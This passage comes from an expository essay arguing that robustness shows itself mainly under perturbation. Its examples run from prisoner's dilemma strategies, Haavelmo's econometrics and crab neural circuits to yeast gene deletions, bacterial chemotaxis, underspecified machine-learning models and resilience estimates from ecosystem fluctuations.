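Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly. When Ann defects by accident, she gets 5, so she defects again. Bob gets 0, so he switches to defecting. Both now get 1, both switch, and they are cooperating again. Each accident lowers their combined score by 5 points. For two always-cooperate players, it lowers the combined score by only 1 point, because neither reacts to it. If each player slips once in a hundred rounds, win-stay, lose-shift earns about 2.95 points a round and always-cooperate about 2.99.

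Another perturbation replaces the partner with one who always defects. Tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, so it earns about 1 point a round. Win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1, so it averages 0.5 points a round, while always-cooperate earns 0.

| Conditions | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
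| Partner of the same kind, no accidents | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Partner of the same kind, rare accidents | 2.25 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Partner who always defects | about 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat ranks last with accidents and first with a constant defector. Which strategy is most robust therefore depends on which of these perturbations is in the stated set, and the row without accidents doesn't indicate either ranking.

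The hidden difference between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate can also affect evolution. Imhof and colleagues describe a population of tit-for-tat players in which a few always-cooperate players appear. As long as nobody makes mistakes, both kinds earn the same, so natural selection favours neither and the share of always-cooperate players can rise by chance. Once that share passes a certain level, always-defect players can invade.

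Something similar happened in research on the game. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Axelrod began holding computer tournaments for strategies, with 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. Tit-for-tat won both, although entrants in the second knew the result of the first and tried to beat it. Imhof and colleagues note that its weakness didn't show because the tournaments had no accidental moves. Tit-for-tat met dozens of different opponents, but the reliability of the moves never varied. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, later reported evolutionary simulations with probabilistic strategies, mutation and selection, in which win-stay, lose-shift was the unexpected success.

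Win-stay, lose-shift does not always recover from accidents either. It does when both players move at the same time, but *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that when players take turns, pairs using win-stay, lose-shift average only 106.5 points a match. That is barely more than the 104.5 for pairs of tit-for-tat players, and far below the 190 for pairs who always cooperate. But when tit-for-tat plays win-stay, lose-shift, their reactions correct the mistakes, and they earn 176.7 and 162.3 points respectively.

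*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* studies strategies that remember only the previous round. It finds that if nobody makes mistakes, exactly the same strategies can enforce cooperation whether players move simultaneously or in turn, but the predictions for these two versions of the game differ once players make mistakes.

### The same problem in economics

Economists faced this problem in the 1940s, when they wanted to know which regularities in their data would survive a change in the economy. Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. Hoover (2012) writes in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* that Haavelmo's work is widely regarded as the foundation document of modern econometrics, although economists have read it in very different ways.

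In the chapter "The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws", Haavelmo (1944) gives the example of a car on a flat, dry road. A driver could run a series of speed tests and find a very accurate relationship between the position of the throttle and the car's maximum speed. The relationship would be enough to drive the car at any chosen speed, but it would not explain how the car works, and it might fail as soon as any part of the car changed.

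Haavelmo called such a relationship one with very little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous, because they hold for some parts of the car whatever happens to the others. To define degrees of autonomy, he imagined all the structures an economy might plausibly have, and then the smaller class in which a given relationship holds. The larger this class is relative to the full set, the more autonomous the relationship. Like robustness, autonomy comes in degrees and depends on a stated set of possible changes.

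A relationship's autonomy is the degree to which it would hold under possible changes, including ones that have never occurred. Its track record reflects only the changes it has actually faced, so even a fragile relationship can hold for decades if nothing disturbs it.

Haavelmo made a related distinction between two kinds of influence. The potential influence of a factor is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed and everything else stayed the same. Its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of data is due to it. If a factor never varies in the data, its factual influence is zero, however large its potential influence. For example, temperature has a large potential influence on engine A, but no factual influence in data collected only on mild days.

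In the simplified economy of Haavelmo's longest example, prices rise when banks lend more than they receive in savings. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so it holds prices down. Suppose for some years the banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds savings and lower it whenever lending falls short. During those years, interest rates and prices go up and down together. Someone who had only these records might conclude that raising the rate raises prices, the reverse of its effect in the model. The pattern is real and may be very steady, but it lasts only as long as the banks keep to their policy.

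Haavelmo saw no formal method for finding out from the data which relationships are autonomous. He thought this required factual knowledge and reasonable assumptions about how the economy works. Koopmans (1949) similarly argued that we can deduce regularities from a known underlying structure, but not the structure from the regularities.

Jacob Marschak, another economist, asked in 1953 when anyone needs to know the structure. In Heckman's account, Marschak answered that a government needs structural knowledge to forecast the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. If it has tried a policy before under the same conditions, it can look up what happened.

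Suppose a bakery has always charged €2 a loaf and sells 100 loaves a day. While nothing changes, the baker can forecast sales without any theory of demand. If a new tax then raises the price to €2.20, the baker can no longer forecast from past sales, because they were all made at €2. If the price had previously moved between €1.80 and €2.50 for other reasons, such as the cost of flour, the baker could use the old sales at €2.20, as long as customers react to a tax in the same way as to any other price rise.

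Marschak's own example was also a tax on a product, and it depends on the forecaster being able to connect the new policy to something that has varied before. Heckman suggests that the method might fail for a tax that changes at random, in an economy where people have never faced that kind of uncertainty. His later lecture slides, *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023), treat carrying a result from one environment to another and forecasting the effects of something that has never happened as separate problems.

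Marschak also observed that different decisions require different amounts of structural knowledge, often much less than all of it. Someone choosing an engine can rely on a mild-weather test if they will drive only in mild weather. If they will also drive in winter, they need to know the cold end of the engine's performance curve, but not the hot end.

### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Testing in more environments helps, but the original argument still applies to every environment left out. Suppose an engine scores 6 at 0 °C, 10 °C and 20 °C. Its performance curve may be flat, with *f*(*e*) = 6 at every temperature. But the curve

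*g*(*e*) = 6 − 0.008 × *e*(*e* − 10)(*e* − 20)

passes through the same three points, because the last term is zero at each of them. At 5 °C it gives a score of 3, and at 15 °C a score of 9. For any finite list of test temperatures, one can build a curve like this that matches every result and differs at every other temperature.

The three results don't rule out *g*, but hardly anyone would expect a real engine to behave that way, because we know something about engines. For example, if an engineer knows that performance can't change by more than 0.2 points per degree, an engine that scores 6 at two temperatures ten degrees apart must score at least 5 everywhere between them. The engineer can't establish that limit from the three results alone.

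Marschak made a stronger assumption for the same purpose. He assumed supply and demand were straight lines, so a few observations were enough to determine them at every price. Heckman points out that without an assumption about the shape of the curve, past prices would have to cover the whole range that matters under the new tax.

When the stated set of perturbations is finite, complete testing is possible in principle. Fifty simulated tests are enough to show whether a network of 50 power stations can survive the loss of any one of them, but checking every combination of losses would take about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing each condition separately doesn't cover the combinations.

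Other conditions are never listed. Axelrod's tournaments used one set of payoffs, but *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that infinitely many sets satisfy the definition of the prisoner's dilemma. The choice can greatly affect how people play. Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat to the tournaments, and Albert Chammah had earlier compared seven versions of the game and found that cooperation rates ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. The rate was lowest when a lone defector won 50 points and the other player lost 50, while mutual cooperation earned each player only 1. If the 50s became 200s, a single defection could wipe out tit-for-tat's gains from a long run of cooperation, so it is unclear whether tit-for-tat would still win a tournament.

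The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a borderline case for win-stay, lose-shift. A player who always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, which is the same as two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other without accidents. Imhof and colleagues show that if the defector's average is any higher than the reward for mutual cooperation, constant defection beats win-stay, lose-shift in evolution when these are the only two strategies. Raising the top payoff from 5 to 5.1 would therefore be enough for constant defection to win.

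Gluck and colleagues write that the possible sources of variation are unbounded, and that nobody can be certain what is robust in the real world because nobody can describe the real world completely. Haavelmo had the same worry about economics, where he saw no limit to the number of factors that might influence an outcome. In his worst case, each of a great many factors is nearly constant most of the time but occasionally changes a lot, so some important factor is almost always changing, and it is usually a different one each time. In his experience, far fewer factors mattered in practice, but he thought only actual trials could show whether this was so.

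## Experiments that separated systems which had looked alike

Researchers have run trials of this kind on nerve circuits, yeast, bacteria and trained AI models, and have often found systems that behaved almost identically in ordinary conditions but very differently outside them. Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, argue that we should expect this of complex systems, because most of their complexity exists to cope with harsh conditions and adds little to their basic function. The organisation that makes them robust is therefore "hidden during normal function".

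The main example is clothing. Paper and cloth both consist of fibres, but cloth takes more work to make because the fibres have to be spun into yarn and woven. In an ideal environment, a paper garment would do just as well as a cloth one. Outfits for bad weather usually have three layers. Someone who knew nothing about clothes would learn little about the layers by looking at complete outfits, and more by taking away one layer at a time. The wearer suffers in wind and rain without the outer layer, and in the cold without the middle one.

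Doyle and Csete also explain why systems that do the same job can differ so much inside. A wardrobe with ten garments of each of ten types allows ten billion outfits with one garment of each type. The same hundred garments can form more than 10³⁰ random heaps. Outfits are a tiny fraction of the heaps, but there are so many outfits that two people who dress independently will hardly ever choose the same one. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of a nerve circuit's possible settings work, but that fraction still contains a huge number of settings.

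### Crab nerves in warm water

The neuroscientist Eve Marder and her colleagues have studied this in the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*. A small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the crab's stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives the movements that filter food. Three groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence. The circuit keeps up this rhythm in a dish, where experimenters can control its surroundings. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter for the rhythm vary two- to sixfold.

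In summer, a crab in shallow water can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single day. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed the circuits of seven crabs from 7 to 23 °C. Their rhythm became about four times as fast, going from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each group of neurons still started and stopped firing at almost the same point in the cycle, so the relative timing was robust to this change in temperature.

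It isn't obvious how the circuit keeps its timing, because heat speeds up some processes in a neuron more than others. Biologists measure this with Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If a process has rate *R*₀ at temperature *T*₀, its rate at temperature *T* is

*R*(*T*) = *R*₀ × Q₁₀^((*T* − *T*₀)/10)

Suppose two processes balance each other at 11 °C, and one has a Q₁₀ of 2 and the other a Q₁₀ of 3. The second process speeds up relative to the first by a factor of 1.5 at 21 °C and 2.25 at 31 °C, so a small mismatch can grow into a large one. Tang and colleagues measured two currents that have opposite effects on when one of the neurons fires, and found Q₁₀ values from 1.9 to 3.8 for the currents' properties.

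They also simulated 1,270 neurons that all fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C but differed in the strengths of seven electrical currents. When they lowered the simulated temperature to 7 °C in steps, about 60% of the neurons kept bursting at every temperature, but more slowly as it got colder. The other 40% either stopped bursting at some temperatures or sped up as they cooled over part of the range. The same temperature rule applied to every neuron, so these differences came from the strengths of the currents.

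One simulated neuron fired steady single spikes at 7 °C, bursts at 11 °C, single spikes again at 15 °C, and bursts at 19 and 23.5 °C. Someone who tested it only at 11, 19 and 23.5 °C would have found nothing wrong. A realistic neuron model can therefore pass every test and still fail at a temperature between the ones tested.

### Heating the circuits until they fail

The real circuits had all tolerated temperatures up to 23 °C. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) tested higher temperatures in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*. They kept 32 crabs in water at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks, then removed the circuits and warmed them from 7 °C towards 31 °C in steps of 4 °C.

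At the five temperatures up to 23 °C, the three groups had similar rhythms. A few differences in timing were statistically significant, but they were small and may not matter to the animal. Above 23 °C many of the circuits "crashed", as the researchers put it, at different temperatures and in different ways. In some, a normal rhythm alternated with periods of failure. In others, one type of neuron fell almost silent while the other two kept bursting, or two fell silent while the third fired continuously. A few circuits still had a robust rhythm at 31 °C.

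Tang and colleagues reasoned that circuits built alike should all crash in more or less the same way. The circuits crashed in different ways, which is evidence that their internal settings had differed all along. Heat damage is a less likely explanation, because the researchers analysed only circuits that recovered when cooled, and when they heated one of these a second time, it crashed in much the same way as before.

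The temperature at which the crabs had been kept also mattered. At 31 °C, circuits from the coldest tanks had less regular rhythms than circuits from the other two groups. Nobody could have predicted this from the rhythm's speed between 7 and 23 °C, which did not differ significantly between the groups. The result goes further than the argument about a single static environment requires, because the circuits matched at five temperatures and differed at the next two.

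A circuit in a dish might be unusually fragile because it has lost its connections to the rest of the animal. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports a test on living crabs. Researchers warmed the crabs from 11 to 28 °C while recording heart movements in 12 animals and pyloric movements in nine. Both rhythms sped up and then became irregular. The animals differed in the temperature at which the heart rhythm began to fail and in how it recovered on cooling.

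The chemicals that reach a circuit can also change how much heat it tolerates. In *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*, Haddad and Marder removed the inputs that normally supply the circuit with neuromodulators, substances that adjust how neurons behave. This made the rhythm less stable when heated. Adding proctolin or oxotremorine made it more robust, while serotonin made it less robust. A description of the circuit's robustness to heat is therefore incomplete, even for one crab, unless it includes the chemical conditions.

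### Acid, alkali and heat together

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, also tested the effects of acidity, using 15 pyloric circuits and 15 cardiac circuits, which drive the crab's heart. All 30 had a normal rhythm at the usual pH of 7.8. The researchers then changed the pH of the surrounding liquid by about half a unit every 15 minutes, down to 5.5 and up to 10.4.

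Both rhythms generally persisted between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a roughly 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. In the strongest acid, 14 of the 15 pyloric circuits stopped firing, while only six of the 15 cardiac circuits became less rhythmic. The order reversed in alkali, where the pyloric circuits kept a normal rhythm for more of the time than the cardiac ones at pH 9.3 and 9.8. The two kinds of circuit use almost the same set of ion channel genes, so a list of those genes would not have been enough to predict this reversal.

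All the circuits had a normal rhythm at the start, but some were faster than others. Pyloric circuits that were slow at pH 7.8 tended to be slow at extreme pH too, so the ordinary recordings contained some information about behaviour under stress. But Haley and colleagues could learn this only by testing the circuits at both ordinary and extreme pH.

The stomatogastric ganglion also contains a second, slower circuit for chewing, which is usually silent in a dish. At pH 8.8 or above, a rhythm resembling this circuit's normal one appeared in ten of the 15 preparations. Recordings made only at pH 7.8 might not have shown that the ganglion could do this.

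Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, combined the two kinds of stress. They warmed pyloric circuits from 11 °C in steps of 2 °C, in normal, acidic or alkaline liquid. The rhythms in the three liquids were hard to tell apart until shortly before they failed. But they failed at lower temperatures in extreme acid and extreme alkali than at more moderate pH, so the extreme pH had reduced the circuits' margin of safety.

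### One circuit before and after a shock

Different crabs may differ in some visible way that nobody measured. Rue, Alonso and Marder (2022) largely avoided this problem in *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit* by comparing each circuit with itself.

The researchers bathed neural circuits from 14 crabs in liquid with 2.5 times the normal amount of potassium, which disrupts the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The neurons they recorded typically fell silent and then recovered over the next 20 minutes, while the potassium was still high. The researchers returned the circuits to normal liquid for 20 minutes, repeated the treatment, and then did so again. The neurons started firing again sooner in the second and third rounds than in the first.

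This improvement did not show when the neurons were back in normal liquid between treatments. There, the researchers found no significant change in how often the neurons burst or in the number of spikes per burst. In three experiments, the improvement lasted through a six-hour wait between the third and fourth treatments. The median time to the first spike was 1.4 minutes in the fourth treatment, compared with 8.8 minutes in the first. A period in low potassium, or an injected current that made the neuron's voltage more negative, made the next recovery slower again.

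So a circuit's robustness changed while the measured parts of its ordinary behaviour stayed the same. Rue and colleagues could have missed a small change, and another feature of the firing might have revealed the difference. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to judge robustness from ordinary activity, because most observers would have far less detailed recordings than these.

*Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties* (Mondal, Calabrese and Marder, 2026) used a computer model to show how such a change could stay hidden. The simulated neurons regulate themselves by slowly changing how many ion channels of each kind they have and quickly changing the voltages at which the channels open. The first exposure to high potassium causes a large change in the numbers of channels, and most of that change remains when the potassium returns to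 normal. The quick adjustment then compensates, so the neuron goes back to its usual bursts.

Of 20 simulated neurons, 19 took longer to start bursting in their first exposure to high potassium than in later ones. The other started with channels that already suited high potassium, so it burst almost at once every time. Both quick and slow adjustment were necessary. With only quick adjustment, the example neuron did not resume bursting until the potassium returned to normal. With only slow adjustment, it recovered in high potassium but fell silent at normal levels. Someone who could count the channels could detect the hidden change even at normal potassium.

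Robustness and ordinary activity sometimes do change together. When a pyloric circuit loses its supply of neuromodulators for a long time, its rhythm stops and later returns by itself. More-Potdar and Golowasch, in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal*, tested the recovered rhythm by changing the temperature and found that robustness had returned at the same time as the activity. The return of a normal rhythm was therefore a correct sign of restored robustness in these circuits, but a normal rhythm would not have revealed the change that potassium caused.

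### Two mechanisms for taking turns

In the crab experiments described so far, the researchers inferred hidden differences from how the circuits responded. Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, instead built circuits with a known difference. They took pairs of crab neurons that do not normally fire by themselves and connected them through a computer, which read their voltages and injected the currents that real connections would have produced. Each neuron inhibited the other, so the two took turns firing.

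Activity can pass from one neuron to its partner in two basic ways. In "release", the active neuron stops inhibiting its partner, and in "escape", the inhibited neuron overcomes the inhibition. The researchers could switch a pair from one mechanism to the other by changing the voltage at which the artificial connection became active.

They then varied the strength of the connection and of another current in ten circuits of each kind. The release circuits kept taking turns over a wide range of combinations, while the escape circuits needed the two strengths to match closely. But when the researchers warmed the circuits, the escape circuits held up better, so neither mechanism is simply the more robust one.

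For some combinations of strengths, the two kinds of circuit were statistically indistinguishable in a given feature, such as how fast they alternated or how many spikes they fired in each burst. Morozova and colleagues conclude that it is "practically impossible" to identify a circuit's mechanism without perturbing it. This seems a little too strong, because in their own data an escape neuron was active for about 20% of each cycle and a release neuron for about 42%. Anyone who already knew what this difference meant could have used it as a clue, although other differences between the neurons might obscure it in a natural circuit.

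### Yeast with missing genes

A model study of the crab circuit, *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, found that blocking one current can have qualitatively different effects at high and low temperatures, because different currents can do the same job at different temperatures. Geneticists face a similar problem on a much larger scale when they delete a gene and see no apparent effect.

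Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. Researchers have built collections of strains that each lack a different one, and about 80% of the deletions have no obvious effect when the yeast grows in warm, nutrient-rich broth. This result alone is not enough to conclude that yeast is extremely robust to losing genes, or that most of its genes do very little.

Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, ran 1,144 assays in which they grew the strains in the presence of various chemicals or under other stresses, such as a lack of particular nutrients. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. The exact percentage depends on how small an effect counts and on how one allows for chance results, which are a concern with more than a thousand assays. Still, the difference from rich medium is very large.

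Deleting a yeast gene can be harmless in rich medium for at least two reasons. Another gene may be able to do the same job. Yeast has three genes, *TPK1*, *TPK2* and *TPK3*, for the active part of an enzyme that helps control growth, and a cell normally survives with any one of them but not if all three are deleted. Alternatively, the gene's function may not be needed in rich medium. Yeast uses *HIS3* to make histidine, one of the building blocks of proteins. Rich medium already contains histidine, so a strain without *HIS3* grows well there but can't grow on a medium that lacks it.

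Deleting a gene may leave growth in rich medium unchanged because another gene backs it up, or because the gene is needed only in other conditions. Different experiments distinguish the two cases. To look for a backup, a geneticist keeps the medium the same and deletes a second gene as well. If each deletion is harmless alone but the two together stop growth, each gene can compensate for the loss of the other. To find out whether the gene is needed in other conditions, the geneticist deletes only that gene and changes the medium. Both experiments can give a positive result for the same gene, for instance if its backup works only in some conditions.

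Only the backup explanation implies robustness. A yeast with a backup withstands a loss that would otherwise have harmed it, but deleting *HIS3* in a medium full of histidine doesn't test robustness, because the deletion could not have affected growth there. Testing thoroughly for backups is also much more work than deleting genes one at a time. If 5,000 genes are harmless to delete individually, they form about 12.5 million pairs, and some backups involve three genes, as the *TPK* genes do.

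Regulation can also hide genetic changes less drastic than a deletion. If a gene's protein switches off its own production at a certain level, a mutation that raises the maximum production rate will barely change the amount of protein, because the switch operates more often. Gjuvsland, Plahte and Omholt (2007), in *Threshold-dominated regulation hides genetic variation in gene expression networks*, simulated 1,134 small gene networks with such feedback and randomly changed the production rates by up to half in either direction. The amounts of protein from genes inside the feedback varied less than the amount from a gene that regulated nothing. This effect was strongest when the switch was sharp, and it disappeared if a change pushed the protein too far from its switching level.

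### Bacteria that keep one property and lose others

*E. coli* moves towards food by running and tumbling. If researchers add an attractive chemical evenly throughout the liquid, the bacteria tumble less for a while and then return to their earlier rate, even though the chemical is still there. This return, called adaptation, lets a bacterium keep responding to further changes, whatever the current level of the chemical.

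In *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1999), Alon and colleagues tested whether adaptation depends on having exactly the right amounts of the proteins involved. They engineered bacteria with different amounts of these proteins, including a roughly hundredfold range of CheR, and measured their tumbling before and after adding an attractant. The usual tumbling rate and the time adaptation took varied greatly with the amount of protein, but the precision of adaptation, meaning how closely the bacteria returned to their own earlier rate, hardly changed.

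A simplified version of a model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler explains how this is possible. Let *A* be the activity of the bacterium's receptors, which makes it tumble. An attractant lowers *A*. Small chemical tags on the receptors, whose number is *M*, raise it. CheR adds tags at a constant rate *r*, while another protein removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *bA*. The number of tags therefore changes at the rate

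d*M*/d*t* = *r* − *bA*

The activity *A* settles at *r*/*b*, regardless of the amount of attractant. If *r* is 2 and *b* is 1, it settles at 2. When an attractant suddenly lowers the activity to 0.5, CheR adds tags faster than CheB removes them until the activity is back at 2. Doubling the amount of CheR raises *r* to 4, so the activity settles at 4, but it still returns to that level after any lasting change in the attractant.

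Unlike the crab circuits, these bacteria looked very different from each other in an unchanging liquid, because some tumbled far more than others. Yet the unusual ones adapted just as precisely as the rest, so differences in ordinary behaviour are not a safe guide to differences in robustness. Nobody could have checked this precision in the unchanging liquid, because the bacteria had nothing to adapt to.

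### Trained models with the same score

Computer scientists face the same problem with AI models, because they usually train a model on one set of examples and test it on similar ones. In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) recommend that whenever a system performs well in a demonstration, people ask how well that performance would survive realistic changes in the task or environment. They caution that a lower score after a change is not in itself a sign of fragility, since the change may make the task harder for any system, even an ideal one. Comparing several systems under the same change is more informative.

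In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison was unusually clean because all the copies used the same training examples and method, and differed only in chance details such as the order of the examples.

On ordinary test questions, the 100 copies performed almost identically, answering between 83.6% and 84.8% correctly. The researchers then gave them sentences designed to expose a shortcut. A model can often guess correctly by assuming that one sentence implies a second if it contains all of the second's words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions of this type, the copies scored from 0% to 66.2%.

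The gap between the models was only 1.2 percentage points on the ordinary test but 66 points on the altered one. Knowing how the models were trained would not have helped predict the larger gap, because they were all trained the same way. The experiment comes close to the ideal case in the argument that robustness can only be identified under perturbation.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) found the problem well beyond one language model. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, 50 copies of an image classifier were trained from different random starting points but were otherwise the same. They had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more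 on some kinds of altered images, such as pixelated ones. The paper reports similar effects in medical models, including one for detecting eye disease that was tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from its training data.

The models in both studies are old and very weak by current standards. Even for a stronger model, a high score on a single try doesn't show how consistently it would answer if the questions were reworded. For example, a model might answer 97% of questions correctly when it sees each one once, but when a tester writes five versions of every question, it might get all five right for only 86% of the questions.

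Random slips alone could account for the whole drop of 11 points, even if rewording a question makes no difference to the model. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time, because 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. To measure robustness to rewording, the tester would need to compare five tries at the original question with one try at each of the five versions.

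## Inferring robustness without a deliberate perturbation

People can tell that a wine glass is fragile by looking at it, without dropping it. Fragility is a lack of robustness, so this is a difficulty for Gluck and colleagues' claim that robustness is "only identifiable" where there is variation and perturbation.

There seem to be four ways to judge a system's robustness without deliberately perturbing it. One can know how the system works, watch its small everyday fluctuations, rely on a pattern across many similar systems, or assume that its performance changes gradually. If any of these works without a perturbation anywhere, then robustness can be identified without perturbation.

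### Knowing how the system works

Philosophers call fragility a disposition, meaning a property about what a thing would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. Robustness is also a disposition, so an engine can be robust to cold even if it never leaves a heated garage.

Many philosophers think that a disposition such as fragility has a basis, a structure in the object that is responsible for it. Glass breaks easily because it hardly bends and because tiny cracks in its surface spread under stress. An inspector can find that structure without striking the glass. But to conclude that the glass is fragile, the inspector also has to know that things with this structure break when struck, and people learned that by breaking other things that had it.

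Striking the glass isn't always a reliable test either. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire gets a shock and wrongly concludes that it was already live. David Lewis imagined the opposite case, a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and would make it unbreakable the moment someone struck it.

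In both stories, the test changes the property it is meant to measure. The crab circuits that recovered faster after an earlier dose of potassium are a milder, real example, because each later dose acted on a circuit that the previous one had altered. For systems like these, inspection could be better evidence than a test if someone already knows what to look for.

Engineers go further than inspection and calculate robustness from a model. Suppose a heating and cooling unit checks a room once a minute and corrects a fraction *k* of the difference between the actual temperature and the target. If the difference is *x*ₙ now, a minute later it is

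*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *kx*ₙ = (1 − *k*)*x*ₙ

With *k* = 0.5, the difference halves every minute. It shrinks toward zero as long as *k* is between 0 and 2, so the unit could be almost four times as powerful as the engineer thought before the temperature began to swing out of control. This factor of four is a stability margin, and the engineer can calculate it without disturbing any room.

Suppose the thermometer's readings arrive a minute late. The equation becomes *x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *kx*ₙ₋₁, and the difference dies out only if *k* is between 0 and 1, so the margin falls from four to two. While the room stays exactly at its target, *x* is zero with or without the delay, so the engineer can't tell from a record of the undisturbed room which equation is right. Someone has to change the temperature and time the response, or have done so before with the same kind of thermometer. Good performance under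 the model doesn't mean the margin is large either, since a controller can be optimal for its model and have almost no margin, as John Doyle showed in 1978.

The calculation for tit-for-tat was different because the strategy consists entirely of its rules. We can derive the average of 2.25 points with rare accidents from those rules and the payoffs, without playing a match. If a perturbation has to be an actual event, this is a counterexample to the claim that robustness can only be identified under perturbation. However, the derivation does include a hypothetical accident and its consequences. Gluck and colleagues could probably accept this, since they allow that engineers can use theory to prepare for conditions that nobody has met.

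An AI model is an intermediate case. Researchers can inspect it completely, because it consists of numbers called weights, but they can't easily work out from the weights how it will behave on unfamiliar data. To look for an easier way to predict this, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, 2026) calculated statistics from the weights of 116 models and compared them with how much accuracy each model lost on unfamiliar data. Several of these statistics describe whether a layer acts strongly in a few directions or more evenly in many.

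When Bae and colleagues pooled all the models, the correlation was only 0.245. When they sorted the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method and chose a statistic for each group, the absolute correlation averaged 0.824. In some groups, though, a higher value of the statistic went with a larger loss of accuracy, and in others with a smaller one. Bae and colleagues chose each group's statistic using models they had already tested on unfamiliar data, so their predictions from weights depend on earlier perturbations of similar models.

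The groups are also small, with 5 to 16 models each. A statistic unrelated to robustness will rank five models perfectly, forwards or backwards, one time in 60, and the researchers had several statistics to choose from. In six of the 15 groups, the number of weights predicted robustness at least as well. Their better evidence comes from new families of models for brain recordings, genomes and proteins, where they wrote down the expected direction before testing and were right each time.

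Finding out what a trained model relies on can require varied conditions. The method in *From Training to Deployment* (2026) looks for spurious features, which merely happened to accompany the right answer in training. The model's sensitivity to these features should vary across environments, while its sensitivity to genuine causes should not. The method therefore needs several sufficiently different environments, and it can misclassify a genuine cause as spurious if the causes themselves shift.

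### Small fluctuations in ordinary conditions

Ecologists can't burn down a rainforest to see how fast it grows back, but under some conditions they can infer this from its small fluctuations.

Let *x*ₙ be how far a system is from its equilibrium at step *n*, for example how much denser or sparser a forest is than usual in a given month. *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density* uses a simple model of a system that returns to its mean:

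*x*ₙ₊₁ = *ax*ₙ + *σ*ηₙ

Here *a* is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step, between 0 and 1. ηₙ is a random push with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and *σ* sets the size of the pushes. If a drought displaces the system by 10 units and *a* is 0.5, the deviation shrinks on average to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If *a* is 0.9, an average of about 7.3 units rem

 after three steps.

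To find *a* without a drought, multiply both sides of the equation by *x*ₙ and average over a long record. The random push has nothing to do with *x*ₙ, so its term averages to zero, which leaves

average of *x*ₙ₊₁*x*ₙ = *a* × average of *x*ₙ²

So *a* is the correlation between each value and the next, known as the lag-one autocorrelation. The variance *V* also depends on *a*. Squaring both sides and averaging gives *V* = *a*²*V* + *σ*², so *V* = *σ*²/(1 − *a*²). If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the pushes stay the same size, the variance rises from about 1.3*σ*² to 5.3*σ*².

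A system that is losing its ability to recover should therefore show rising autocorrelation and variance. According to *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, recovery from small perturbations provably slows down near a broad class of tipping points, where a system is about to shift abruptly to another state. Researchers call this critical slowing down and use it as an early warning.

The method comes closer than inspection to refuting the claim, because it needs neither a deliberate disturbance nor another system for comparison. But it needs the random pushes. If *σ* were zero, the deviation would stay at zero whatever the value of *a*, and we couldn't distinguish a forest that recovers quickly from one that hardly recovers, even with a million steps of the record. Small perturbations were happening all along, so the environment wasn't static in the relevant sense.

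Droughts and fires let researchers check the method on real vegetation. They searched satellite records for sudden losses of vegetation and fitted a recovery curve to 11,538 of them, at 10,620 places. They then estimated the recovery rates at the same places from autocorrelation and variance. The estimates followed the theory well when they used microwave measurements of vegetation density from 1992 to 2017, but the link was much weaker when they used an index of greenness.

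Even with the microwave data, the estimates from autocorrelation were mostly too low and those from variance mostly too high, so the researchers recommended correcting them with the observed recoveries. The method can then cover places that have had no large shock. Among places with a clear trend, the share losing resilience rose from 28% in 1992–2004 to 59% in 2004–2017.

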